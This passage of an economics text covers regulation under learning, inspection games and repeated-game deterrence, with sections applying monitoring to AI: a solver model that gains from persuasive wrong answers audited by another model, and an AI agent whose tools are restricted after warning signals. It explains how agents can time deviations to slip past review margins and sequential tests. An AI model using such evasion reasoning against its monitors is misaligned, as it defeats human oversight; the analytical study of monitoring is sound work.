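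Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed entry tax and a hard quota, with no further tax, give the best possible guarantee. The quota is the level that maximises the sum of the two parties' expected payoffs at the initial belief. Here the sum is 1.2l − 0.1l², so the quota is 6. The entry tax equals the developer's expected gain from going that far without learning, which is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. The regulator's guaranteed payoff, including the tax, is also 3.6.

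No scheme can guarantee more, because the developer may learn nothing. The regulator could then collect at most the joint gain, which is never more than 3.6.

Under this scheme, learning never hurts the regulator. The prospect of learning makes entry more attractive to the developer, so it still enters and pays the tax. If bad news makes the developer stop before level 6, the regulator also prefers that to continuing to the quota, because it is more cautious than the developer. If the developer does not stop early, it ends at 6, as it would have without learning. For example, a developer that learned the truth immediately after entering would go to 6 if the technology were beneficial and stop at zero if it were harmful, and the regulator's expected payoff would be 8.4.

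The tax has to fall on entry, because a tax on each level would distort the decision to stop. Suppose the regulator kept the quota of 6 but charged 0.6 a level. A developer that learned nothing would be willing to go to 6 and pay 3.6. But if early results move the chance of a beneficial technology to 0.75 or 0.85, with equal probability, then at 0.75 the developer expects 0.5 a level, less than the tax, and quits without paying anything. The regulator's expected payoff falls to 2.55. With the entry tax, the developer goes to 6 in either case and the regulator still gets 3.6.

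### How a linear tax can fail without bound

Without a quota, a tax on each level can be far worse. Suppose the regulator charges 0.7 a level. A developer that could learn nothing would expect to gain 0.6 a level before tax, so it would stay out. But suppose an early test exposes some of the harmful technologies. The developer passes with probability 0.93, and passing raises the chance that its technology is beneficial to 0.86. After passing, it expects to gain 0.72 a level before tax. This is slightly more than the tax at every level, so it continues as far as the technology can go.

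The regulator gains from each further level at first, but the possible harm grows with the square of the level.

| Highest level the technology can reach | Regulator's expected payoff, tax included |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 0.4 |
| 50 | −97 |
| 100 | −519 |

Raising the tax to 0.9 does not solve the problem, because a test that raises the chance to 0.96 has the same effect. For any tax below 1 per level, some test has this effect, and any tax above 1 stops even a technology that everyone knows to be beneficial.

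Koh and Sanguanmoo call the cause weak optimism, meaning that the developer is confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same belief would stop. In the example, a regulator with a belief of 0.86 would stop at about level 5, leaving tax revenue aside.

The developer in this example is indifferent to risk, but a developer that dislikes risk can also cause unbounded losses. In another of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, there is no tax and both parties are risk-averse. Bad news is likely to arrive during development if the technology is harmful, so the developer grows more confident while none arrives. It continues only if the odds that the technology is beneficial rise exponentially, so the chance of unknowingly developing a harmful one shrinks exponentially. The regulator's loss from a harmful technology also grows exponentially, and it grows faster than this chance shrinks if the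 regulator is more than twice as risk-averse as the developer.

Suppose the odds that the technology is harmful are even at the start, and the risk-aversion parameters are 0.5 and 1.5. The chance that the technology is harmful and the developer has reached level 10 without bad news is then about one in 44,000. The loss in that case is about 3.3 million, so the expected loss is 74. At level 20, the expected loss is about 11,000.

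For a wide class of schemes without a quota, including a linear tax, the worst way of learning follows the same pattern. The developer learns nothing for a while, and then bad news becomes just likely enough that its absence keeps the developer willing to continue. Under a linear tax, the developer needs more confidence to continue, so bad news has to come at a higher rate, but development can still go on. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider such learning natural for technologies whose harms come as rare disasters, because every stretch without a disaster makes the technology seem safer.

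A quota prevents the runaway loss because the developer's optimism no longer matters once the developer reaches the quota. With the entry tax and the quota of 6, the regulator gets a payoff of 5.3 in the test that led to a loss of 519 under the linear tax. A tax that rises steeply enough with each level can also prevent unbounded losses, and the quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

The quota also stops a developer that has become certain the technology is beneficial, even though both parties would gain from going further. The regulator cannot make an exception for strong optimism, because for any exception there is a way of learning that would leave the regulator worse off. The quota makes the regulator give up a lot if the developer learns well. For example, if the developer always found out the truth immediately, a quota of 60 would do no harm and would bring the regulator an expected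 48 from the technology itself, compared with 4.8 under the quota of 6. The theorem is therefore most useful to a regulator that has little idea how the developer learns and fears very large harms.

The best quota also depends on how much the regulator values tax revenue. If it ignored tax revenue, the regulator in the example would stop development at 3. It allows 6 because the entry tax gives it the developer's expected gains. If the regulator cares little about revenue, the best quota is close to 3.

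The regulator also has to be able to enforce the quota. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator sees the level of development exactly and can make going past the quota unprofitable whatever the developer believes. If the heaviest expected penalty were a fixed 20, a developer that expected to gain 0.72 per level would break the quota whenever it could go at least 28 levels past it. Liability for actual harm would narrow the gap between the developer's interests and the regulator's, but would not close it if the developer could not pay for all of the harm.

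### Moving the quota as the regulator learns

Regulators can also learn, for example from public tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the regulator knows how its own learning will work but not what else the developer will find out, a fixed entry tax and a quota that changes with the regulator's belief give the best guarantee. The result requires the developer to know at least as much as the regulator throughout.

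Suppose a public test at level 3 will either raise the chance that a technology is beneficial to 0.9 or lower it to 0.7, with equal probability. After a good result, the sum of the two parties' payoffs is highest at level 16, so the regulator moves the quota to 16. After a bad result, the sum would be highest at 2.67, but development has already reached 3 and can't be reversed, so the regulator stops development at once. The entry tax equals the developer's expected gain under this plan, 7.0. The regulator's guarantee rises from 3.6 to 6.9, mostly because the regulator can let a promising technology develop much further.

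Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this scheme to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test new products under supervision before all the usual rules apply. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Like the scheme, a sandbox lets firms experiment within a limit, but it does not normally tax away everything they expect to gain. In the model, the regulator changes the quota only in response to its own evidence. If it extended the quota whenever the developer was eager to continue, the developer could go further even when it was only weakly optimistic, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

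## When the inspector has to decide whether to look

The fines in earlier sections relied on a monitor that checks in a fixed share of periods. In practice, an inspector often decides each day whether a check is worth the effort. The detection probability then depends on how the inspector expects the agent to behave, and the agent's behaviour depends on how often it expects inspections.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. In a simple version, looking costs the inspector 2, always catches a deviation and never flags compliance. The inspector is the principal, and catching a deviation spares it a harm of 20. The agent gains 10 by deviating and pays a fine F, which no one receives, if the inspector looks. Both choose at the same time.

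If the inspector always looked, the agent would comply, and looking would be a waste of money. If the inspector never looked, the agent would deviate, and looking would pay. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses at random, with a probability that leaves the other side indifferent. Let v be the probability that the agent deviates and q the probability that the inspector looks. The inspector is indifferent when the expected benefit of a look equals its cost:

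20v = 2, so v = 0.1.

The agent is indifferent when the expected fine equals the gain:

qF = 10, so q = 10/F.

| Fine | Inspector looks | Agent deviates | Cost of looking | Harm from missed deviations | Principal's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 40 | 25% | 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |

Doubling the fine from 20 to 40 halves the inspection rate, but the agent still deviates in one period out of ten. The inspector doesn't count the fine when deciding whether to look, so raising it can't change how common deviations must be before looking is worthwhile. The principal saves 0.5 a period on inspections and loses the same amount through deviations it no longer catches.

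Better inspections reduce deviations. Suppose, as in the running example, that an inspection detects a deviation with probability 0.6 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. An inspection is then worth 12v, so the agent deviates in 17% of periods. With a fine of 40, the inspector has to look in 45% of periods to keep the agent indifferent. Raising the detection rate would bring deviations back towards 10%, which no increase in the fine could do.

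### Committing to a rate

With a fine of 20, an inspector who can commit to looking slightly more than half the time deters the agent completely. The principal's loss falls from 2 to 1, all of it from looking. With a fine of 40, the inspector has to look only a quarter of the time, and the loss falls to 0.5. Becker's case for rare, large fines assumes an inspector who can make this kind of commitment. But once the agent complies, each look adds 2 to the principal's loss and finds nothing, so the inspector is tempted to stop.

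The principal can get around this by hiring an inspector who bears the cost of looking and earns a reward for each deviation caught. If the reward is 200, looking is worthwhile for the inspector as long as the agent deviates at least 1% of the time. At a fine of 20, the principal pays an average of 1 in rewards and loses 0.1 through missed deviations, which is almost as good as commitment. At a fine of 40, the total falls from 1.1 to 0.65, so the higher fine saves money again. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier papers on delegating inspection for this reason, and notes that the inspector and the agent could collude.

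### Tsebelis and his critics

The political scientist George Tsebelis made the result about fines prominent. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), he accused economists of a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as part of nature. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people go out, but police officers relax enforcement when drivers obey the law. Tsebelis applied the same reasoning to regulated industries, economic sanctions and rewards for good behaviour. He argued that in each case changing the agent's payoffs changes how often the inspector looks, so a policymaker who wants to change how often the agent deviates has to change the inspector's payoffs.

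Tsebelis accepted that higher penalties can deter crime in the short run, until the police notice that crime has fallen. His empirical support was indirect. A 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences had found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. But the lack of a clear effect could have many explanations. Tsebelis himself noted that rising crime may lead to harsher penalties, which would hide any deterrent effect in the data.

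William Bianco objected in *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) that the same players meet repeatedly, so the model should repeat the game. Tsebelis had also claimed that his result holds if the police move first and the public reacts. In his argument, however, the police cut back on inspections as soon as the public stops offending, so they never committed to a rate. If they could commit, they would keep inspecting at the rate that deters offending, and the public would comply.

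The result also depends on every look costing the same. Suppose the first inspections cost little and later ones take staff away from more urgent work, so that an additional look costs 4q. The inspector then increases q until 4q equals 20v. At a fine of 20, the inspector still looks half the time and the agent still deviates 10% of the time. At a fine of 40, the inspector looks a quarter of the time, an additional look costs 1, and deviations fall to 5%. The higher fine reduces deviations here because the inspector looks less often, which lowers the cost of an additional look.

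Who receives the fine also matters. If the inspector keeps it, a catch is worth 20 + F, and the agent deviates with probability 2/(20 + F), which is 5% at a fine of 20 and 3.3% at a fine of 40. A bonus for compliance can increase deviations by making looking less attractive to the inspector. If the fine is burned and the inspector has to pay the agent 5 whenever a look finds compliance, the probability of deviation rises to (2 + 5)/(20 + 5), or 28%.

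### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, designed an experiment to test whether higher punishment reduces inspection and leaves crime unchanged. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, report two experiments with 196 subjects in Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector. The computer regrouped them in each of 30 periods.

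A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points to look and received 10 if the inspection uncovered a theft. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the low punishment and the other with the high one, to separate the effect of punishment from that of experience. In equilibrium, half of the potential thieves should steal under either punishment, while the inspection rate should fall from 83% under the low punishment to 20% under the high one.

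Higher punishment reduced inspection and theft, but inspection fell less than predicted, and theft was predicted not to change. The smaller drop in inspection could explain why theft fell. If inspectors still looked 30% of the time at the high punishment, for example, a thief would gain 5 and expect to lose 7.5, so stealing less would be sensible. Rauhut and Junker attribute these departures from the predictions to limits on how people learn and decide, and their computer simulations suggest that both kinds of limit play a part. Each punishment level lasted only 15 periods, however, so the experiments cannot rule out that inspectors would eventually have cut back further and theft would have risen again.

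*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) later extended the test to inspectors' rewards. Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen compared bonuses with fines in an inspection game. According to Agarwal and colleagues, these two experiments and Rauhut's first one show that higher punishment reduces inspection, but offenders respond to it more than the equilibrium predicts. A principal can therefore expect some deterrence from a higher fine even without commitment, but less than if inspection stayed the same.

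### Inspecting in order to learn

Inspections also show where the risks are, which may give an inspector another reason to keep looking. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an inspector facing a risk that comes and goes, such as a tax loophole. Agents get opportunities to deviate only while the risk is high. The inspector cannot see the current risk, but catching a deviation proves that it is high, and looking without catching anything suggests that it is low. If the inspector stops looking, its estimate of the risk drifts back to the long-run average.

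Each agent knows that the risk is high when it gets an opportunity, but does not see the inspection records. It deviates if it expects monitoring below b/γ, where b is its gain and γ the penalty. Che and colleagues compare three inspectors, none of which can commit:

- One ignores past inspections and relies on the long-run average risk.
- A shortsighted one updates its estimate, but looks only when the immediate benefit covers the cost.
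- A forward-looking one also counts the value of what a look would teach it.

The following table applies the paper's equilibrium conditions to the parameters of one of its examples. High and low risk are equally common, full monitoring costs 1.5 per unit of time, and an undetected deviation costs 1. At the original penalty, 30% monitoring deters the agents. Doubling the penalty lowers the required monitoring to 15%.

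| Inspector | Share of opportunities taken | After doubling the penalty | Principal's loss per unit of time | After doubling the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores past inspections | 75% | 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Shortsighted | 82% | 78% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Forward-looking | 67% | 64% | 1.32 | 1.28 |

The shortsighted inspector gains nothing from its data, because it collects them only when looking is already worthwhile. They never lead it to skip a wasteful inspection. Che and colleagues mention that when New York City used data to find illegally divided homes, the share of inspections leading to an order to vacate rose from 13% to over 70%. In their model, a shortsighted inspector that uses data also catches more deviations per inspection than one that ignores them, but the principal's loss is the same. A higher success rate therefore doesn't show that an inspection programme has reduced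 losses. The data do help if complaints or whistleblowers reveal enough deviations without inspections, because the inspector can then learn when not to look.

The forward-looking inspector keeps looking even when the immediate benefit is a little below the cost of looking, since a catch would show that the risk is high and further looks are worthwhile. Once its estimate of the risk has fallen far enough, it cuts monitoring to a partial level until the next catch. Agents expect this persistence, so fewer of them deviate. Che and colleagues describe the inspector's desire to learn as a commitment device.

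They also conclude that higher penalties reduce deviations only with the forward-looking inspector. This holds in comparison with an inspector that ignores its data, but their equilibrium condition implies that deviations also fall slightly with a shortsighted inspector. After the penalty rises, agents remain indifferent only if full monitoring starts at a higher estimated risk, and a shortsighted inspector waits that long only if deviations are rarer. The principal's loss with the shortsighted inspector stays at 1.50, however, so only the forward-looking inspector benefits from the higher penalty.

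In this example, a principal that could commit would monitor 30% of the time, deter everyone and lose 0.45, or 0.225 if the penalty were doubled. The inspector's desire to learn closes less than a fifth of the gap between 1.50 and 0.45. If agents can see the inspection records, it closes none of the gap, because the agents then adjust to the inspector's estimate at every moment and all three inspectors do equally badly.

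### Training a solver and its auditor

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to two AI models in training. A solver answers questions and gains Ω from giving a persuasive but wrong answer. An auditor decides whether to check. The solver receives r_A if its answer is good or nobody checks it, and r_M if the auditor catches a bad answer. The auditor receives r_catch for a catch, pays r_audit for every check, and pays a further r_fp if the answer was good. In equilibrium,

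probability of a good answer = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

probability of a check = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

If a bad answer gains the agent 10, a catch is worth 20 to the auditor, a check costs the auditor 2, and needless checks carry no charge, then the share of good answers is 0.9 and the auditor checks with probability 10/F, where F is the fine, as in the simple game. Charging the auditor 5 for a needless check lowers the share of good answers to 0.72.

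The formula gives the equilibrium, where neither model would gain by changing its behavior alone, but training moves models in small steps that may not reach it or stay there. The principal would also prefer a solver that behaves well with hardly any checks, and when Ω is positive, no fixed rewards in the basic model make that an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training to keep the models near this point.

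In their experiment, the solver writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor then writes a single test meant to expose a mistake, or abstains. Both start from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller measures the results on separate tasks and picks one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring those that have recently worked well while still trying the others. The controller's score counts 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a wrong one that the auditor catches, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that gets through.

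The hallucination rate, here the share of all attempts in which the solver submits a wrong program, fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. There were three baselines:

- Training both models with simple rewards of 0 or 1 ended at 60.8%.
- Training both with the controller's default rewards, held fixed, ended at 59.8%.
- Training the solver alone ended at 62.2%.

The fall is 52% relative to the best baseline. With the fixed default rewards, the auditor behaved much as expected from the inspection game. It almost stopped checking as correct programs became common, and midway through training it abstained 99.7% of the time.

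Much of the improvement came from abstaining more often, though the solver chose its abstentions well. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer, 86% of its programs failed on tasks it would have skipped, compared with 58% on all tasks. But a low hallucination rate proves little by itself, since a solver trained alone with a small reward for abstaining got its rate down to 1% by abstaining 97.5% of the time. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the controller's solver hallucinated on 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for the one trained on simple rewards, but it also solved fewer tasks overall and scored lower on the principal's own measure.

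Each method had only one training run, and ready-made tests supplied reliable verdicts that many real tasks lack. It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. The controller used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. Switching among them at random might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this. The results support varying the rewards more than they support this way of choosing them.

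### Locks instead of inspections

A direct constraint that physically prevents the deviation doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to inspect. In the simple game, suppose a lock costs the principal 1.50 a period, including any useful acts it blocks. If the principal can't commit to inspecting, inspection costs it 2 at every fine in the table, so the lock is better, and raising the fine doesn't change that. If it can commit, inspection costs 1 at a fine of 20 and is better than the lock. A principal that doubts it will keep inspecting therefore has more reason to choose constraints.

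A partial limit can be ineffective. If it halves the agent's gain, the inspector looks half as often and the agent still deviates 10% of the time. If it halves the harm from a deviation, catching one is worth only 10, so the agent deviates 20% of the time and the principal still loses 2. Limiting the harm helps only once the harm falls below the cost of a look. At a harm of 1, the inspector stops looking, the agent always deviates, and the principal loses 1.

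Closing the building site during drying hours makes breaches easier to see and inspections cheaper. If the closure cuts the cost of an inspection from 2 to 0.20, deviations fall from 10% to 1%, and the principal's loss falls to 0.20 plus the value of the useful work the closure prevents.

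## Deterrence in a lasting relationship

A principal that deals with the same agent for years can deter deviations without fines or locks by threatening to stop dealing with the agent. A builder who expects more work from a client could lose that work if he is caught cutting corners, even if he has posted no deposit.

The strength of the threat depends on how much the future of the relationship is worth to the agent. Let u be how much a compliant agent gains each period by staying rather than going elsewhere, and let the discount factor δ be today's value of one unit received next period. With u = 5 and δ = 0.95, a relationship that never ends is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 to the agent. Assume for now that every period is ordinary, so the shortcut always gains the builder 10.

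Suppose the principal ends the relationship with probability p after each flag. The relationship is then worth V to a compliant agent, where

V = u + δ(1 − αp)V.

A deviation gains g now and raises the chance of losing the future by (d − α)p. Complying therefore pays if

δpV ≥ g/(d − α).

The right-hand side is the smallest deterrent fine, 18.18, and the expected loss of future dealings takes the place of the fine. Ending the relationship more often than necessary only destroys value, so the best p is the lowest that still deters. Substituting it into the first equation gives

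V = [u − gα/(d − α)]/(1 − δ).

With d = 0.6 and α = 0.05, this is 81.8, and p is about 0.23. The value is 18.2 short of 100 because of false alarms, which cost the agent 0.91 a period, the same as under the smallest burned fine. Since the agent never deviates, the relationship only ends by mistake, and half of all compliant builders lose the client within 59 periods.

A burned fine hurts only the builder, but when the relationship ends, the principal also loses whatever it gained from his work. This can change whether the principal prefers a threat or a ban. If the shortcut is again useful in one period in ten, and the builder takes it then and gains 25, the relationship is worth 111.8 to him under the threat and 100 under a ban. The principal gains 0.5 a period from useful shortcuts but loses the builder sooner, because the monitor flags those shortcuts too. The principal therefore prefers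 the ban if a compliant period is worth more than about 1.5 to it. With burned fines, it preferred the fine at every error rate at which the fine deterred.

A temporary suspension can also deter the ordinary shortcut. Suspending the builder for six periods after every flag is enough, but five would be slightly too few. The six-period suspension leaves him with a value of 79.9, and in the long run a compliant builder spends 23% of his time suspended.

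### Price wars that nobody caused

The best-known model of this kind, from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), describes a cartel whose firms agree to hold back output but cannot see one another's sales. Each firm sees the market price, which falls both when a rival secretly sells more and when demand is weak. The firms cooperate until the price drops below a trigger level, compete for several periods, and then cooperate again.

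In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm can infer that a low price is due to weak demand. They fight the price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished. But when the price falls, all the firms would gain by agreeing to skip the price war, and if they expect to do so, the threat of one no longer deters cheating.

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti refined the model in 1986. They found that the best cartel switches between only two regimes, the best equilibrium and the worst one. A milder punishment would have to follow a wider range of prices, which would make it harder to tell cheating from bad luck. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that produces a score, like the one with the movable threshold in the discussion of large, rare fines. If the principal always ends the relationship after a score that occurs in only one compliant period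 in a thousand, the relationship is worth 98 to the builder. It was worth 81.8 with the lower threshold, which flags one compliant period in twenty.

Greater patience makes deterrence possible with a worse monitor, but only up to a point. At α = 0.05, the threat of ending the relationship deters if δ is at least 0.82. The minimum δ rises to 0.87 at α = 0.10 and 0.985 at α = 0.19. At α = 0.20, the agent would lose 5 a period to false alarms, which is the full value of compliance, so no amount of patience is enough. Patience also does not reduce the loss of 0.91 a period at α = 0.05, which does not depend on δ.

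People may punish more than is optimal in theory. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment whose treatments included the conditions of Green and Porter's model. Monitoring was a key factor in helping subjects collude, but information about demand did not help and sometimes reduced cooperation. Permanent price wars fit the data better than temporary ones. In the builder's case, ending the relationship permanently after every flag would lower its value from 81.8 to 51.3 without making him comply more often.

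### Judging long records

False alarms do less harm if the principal waits for more evidence. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) analyses a review strategy, in which the principal pays a fixed wage for a set number of periods and then counts the agent's successes. If the agent has met a quota, set somewhat below what steady effort would produce on average, a new review begins. If not, the two sides spend a set number of periods dealing with each other as they would in a single encounter, and then begin a new review.

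To review the builder, the principal would count flags over 100 periods. A compliant builder expects 5 flags, with a standard deviation of 2.2, while one who always takes the shortcut expects 60. If the principal tolerates up to 10 flags, a compliant builder fails the review 1.1% of the time.

The builder can exploit the margin of error. He has about five flags to spare, and each shortcut adds 0.55 on average, so he can take about nine shortcuts in 100 periods before reaching the limit. Longer reviews reduce this problem. In 10,000 periods, a margin of 100 flags is more than four and a half standard deviations, so compliant builders almost never fail, yet it leaves room for only about 180 shortcuts, or 1.8% of periods. Radner therefore makes the margin grow more slowly than the length of the review but faster than its square root, the rate at which the noise grows.

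He proves that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome without a binding contract. They must be patient because the punishment comes so late. At δ = 0.95, a loss 100 periods away counts only 0.6% as much as the same loss today.

Reviews also create bad incentives near their end. An agent who has already met the quota can coast, and one who can no longer reach it has no reason to try. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty longer the further the agent falls short, though he does not know whether this would produce the best possible equilibrium. The principal is also tempted to cut a review short once the agent has done well enough to coast. In Radner's equilibrium, the agent responds by withdrawing effort for a long time.

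The argument also assumes that luck is independent from one period to the next. If the builder has a damp site throughout the review, a long record will not average out his bad luck.

### Testing continuously or in blocks

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, ask which statistical test should decide when cooperation ends for good. In their games, players have agreed to choose actions at random with set probabilities, and each sees only the actions the others took, so an unusual run of actions may be due to deviation or chance. The paper compares this with doping control, where authorities track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions once the accumulated evidence makes it sufficiently unlikely that the athlete is clean.

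One of their tests runs continuously and could be adapted to the builder by keeping a score that starts at 1. Each flag multiplies the score by 12, because a flag is 12 times as likely after a shortcut, and each period without a flag multiplies it by 0.42. A compliant builder's score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the relationship lasts. A builder who takes the shortcut in every period reaches 100 after about five periods.

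This guarantee works only against agents who deviate steadily. The builder could first comply for 50 periods, which would leave his score so close to zero that he could then take the shortcut for about 35 periods before it reached 100.

The other test divides the relationship into blocks and judges each one separately, so good conduct in earlier blocks does not protect the agent in later ones. Capitaine and colleagues show that this deters any pattern of deviation and that the players have reason to carry out their strategies at every stage. But the risk of false punishment builds up. If each block has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of compliant agents will have lost the relationship after 100 blocks. The choice between the tests depends on whether the principal is more worried about punishing compliant agents or about agents who time their deviations.

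A block test can also fail because it counts the wrong thing. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) is mainly a mathematical paper on when one monitor is more informative than another, but an appendix applies the theory to an AI agent whose principal takes away its tools after any block in which at least one task produces a warning signal. An honest agent produces a warning on half of its tasks. One kind of deviation raises this rate to 3/5, and another lowers it to 4/15.

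Liu's condition for deterrence compares the gain from deviating with the chance that a deviating agent loses access. It omits the chance that an honest agent also loses access, which is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ for a block of n tasks, or 99.9% for ten tasks. Liu also mixes up the two signals in the formulas. An agent with a 3/5 chance of a warning on each task avoids restriction with probability (2/5)ⁿ, not (3/5)ⁿ. After both corrections, the first kind of deviation raises the chance of restriction over ten tasks by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The second kind lowers it, so the threat of restriction makes that deviation more attractive.

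The same signals would support a better rule. Over 400 tasks, an honest agent produces about 200 warnings. If the principal restricts access only when the count is below 175 or above 225, an honest agent loses access about 1% of the time. An agent that deviates in the first way throughout loses it about 93% of the time, and one that deviates in the second way throughout almost always loses it. Restricting access can therefore work as a punishment even with a weak monitor, provided the agent cares enough about access 400 tasks later.

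### Holding back the results

The agent can coast because it knows how the review is going. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before information is released. Their effects differ under imperfect monitoring, where releasing information later can be an advantage.

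If δ is 0.99, an endless relationship is worth 500 to the builder. The value falls to 409 if the principal reports flags every period and uses the lowest p that deters. The principal could instead report flags every second period and consider ending the relationship only if both periods produced one. A compliant builder gets two flags in only one of every 400 pairs of periods, on average. To deter the builder, the principal must then end the relationship with probability 0.82 after two flags, but the relationship is worth 454 because the loss from false alarms is about half as large.

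The delay is essential, because if the builder learned after the first period that the monitor had not flagged him, he would know that he could not lose the client at the end of the second, and he would take the shortcut.

Waiting for three flags in a row would cut the cost to a third. But a single shortcut would then rarely decide whether the builder keeps the client, so the client would have to be worth over 7,000 to the builder. Each additional period multiplies the required loss by 20. At the original δ of 0.95, even two periods are too many, because the required loss would be 364 and the builder's future is worth at most 100.

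### Observing more often

Frequent observation can make deterrence impossible if the principal reacts to each reading. Suppose the principal sees a score that builds up continuously. Over a full period, random variation in the score has a standard deviation of 1, and a shortcut shifts the score by 1.9. If the principal judges the builder n times a period, the builder can gain 10/n from a shortcut between judgements, and the shortcut shifts the score by only 1.9/√n of the standard deviation over that stretch. The table gives the relationship's approximate value at δ = 0.95 per full period when the principal chooses the best threshold each time.

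| Judgements per period | Gain from a shortcut | Shift in standard deviations | Best value of the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.90 | 98 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 81 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 50 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.48 | No deterrence |

Each reading contains so little evidence that even a very high score is only slightly more likely after a shortcut. The principal then either punishes too many compliant builders or needs a penalty larger than the relationship is worth. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz, 2007) gives a similar result for cartels.

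The extra readings are harmless if the principal adds them up and judges the total once a period, without showing the builder the readings in between. They are also harmless if the evidence is separate events, such as complaints, that arrive 12 times as often when the builder takes shortcuts. A single complaint is equally strong evidence however short the interval it arrives in, so the loss from false alarms is about 0.91 a period however frequent the readings are.

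When people deal with each other more often, they are more patient between dealings, but each dealing reveals less. A theory that raises patience while holding monitoring fixed can therefore be too optimistic. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) let both patience and monitoring precision vary. They derive a limit on the strength of incentives that depends on discounting, the precision of monitoring, and how much payoffs vary when everyone follows the agreed strategies. The limit is tight when players are very patient and monitoring is very imprecise.

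Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Repeated games with many players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if each player's conduct is subject to separate noise, cooperation is impossible when the monitor's capacity to convey information, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate. A client who hires ten times as many builders without adding inspectors may lose the cooperation of all of them.

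### Paying to continue

Ending a good relationship after a flag is wasteful when the agent could pay a fine instead. Suppose the builder pays the principal 18.18 after each flag and the relationship continues. No court enforces the payment, but the builder has reason to make it because refusing ends the relationship, which is worth far more to him than 18.18. A compliant builder pays 0.91 a period on average, which the principal can return as a higher wage. The relationship is then worth the full 100 to the builder, and the two sides lose nothing to false alarms.

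Payments can also deter the builder when the monitor is too inaccurate for the threat of ending the relationship to work on its own. At α = 0.20, the builder must pay 25 after each flag, or 5 a period on average. If the principal raises the builder's wage by 5, the builder still expects 100 from the relationship and will pay 25 to keep it. At δ = 0.95, the scheme works as long as the required payment is at most 95, so the detection gap can be as small as about 0.105.

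*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) develops the general theory of contracts that the parties enforce themselves. Levin finds that the best contract often takes the same simple form in every period, and that it needs only two levels of pay when effort is hidden. The value of the relationship limits what either side can credibly promise. When the agent's costs are hidden, this limit may make it best for the agent to supply the same inefficient effort whatever its costs, much as a ban stops the builder's shortcuts even in periods when they would be useful. Goldlücke and Kranz (2012) study repeated games with payments more generally.

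Such payments work only if both sides can see the flag. If only the principal saw it, the principal could claim a flag in every period and collect the money.

Parties can also compensate each other with future favours. After a flag, the principal might give the builder a less profitable job that saves the principal money. This moves value from the builder to the principal without ending the relationship. According to *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships*, Hörner and Takahashi showed in 2016 that when signals are public, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks with the square root of 1 − δ. Reducing 1 − δ from 0.05 to 0.0125 would therefore roughly halve the shortfall.

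In *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky compare public schemes with ones in which a principal or mediator watches privately and gives no feedback. When the signals identify deviations well enough, withholding feedback can still do better at a given level of patience, but the shortfall from the efficient outcome shrinks no faster than under public schemes as patience grows. This weakens the case for long reviews, which are most useful when the parties have no good way to transfer value between them.

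### Deposits and standing

Watson (2021) notes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts rely partly on outside enforcement and partly on the parties' wish to continue the relationship. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) combines the two for networks that pay independent operators to supply storage, wireless coverage or computing power. An operator that fails an audit loses part of its deposit and earns a lower rate until it passes again. Software applies both penalties automatically, so nobody can waive them.

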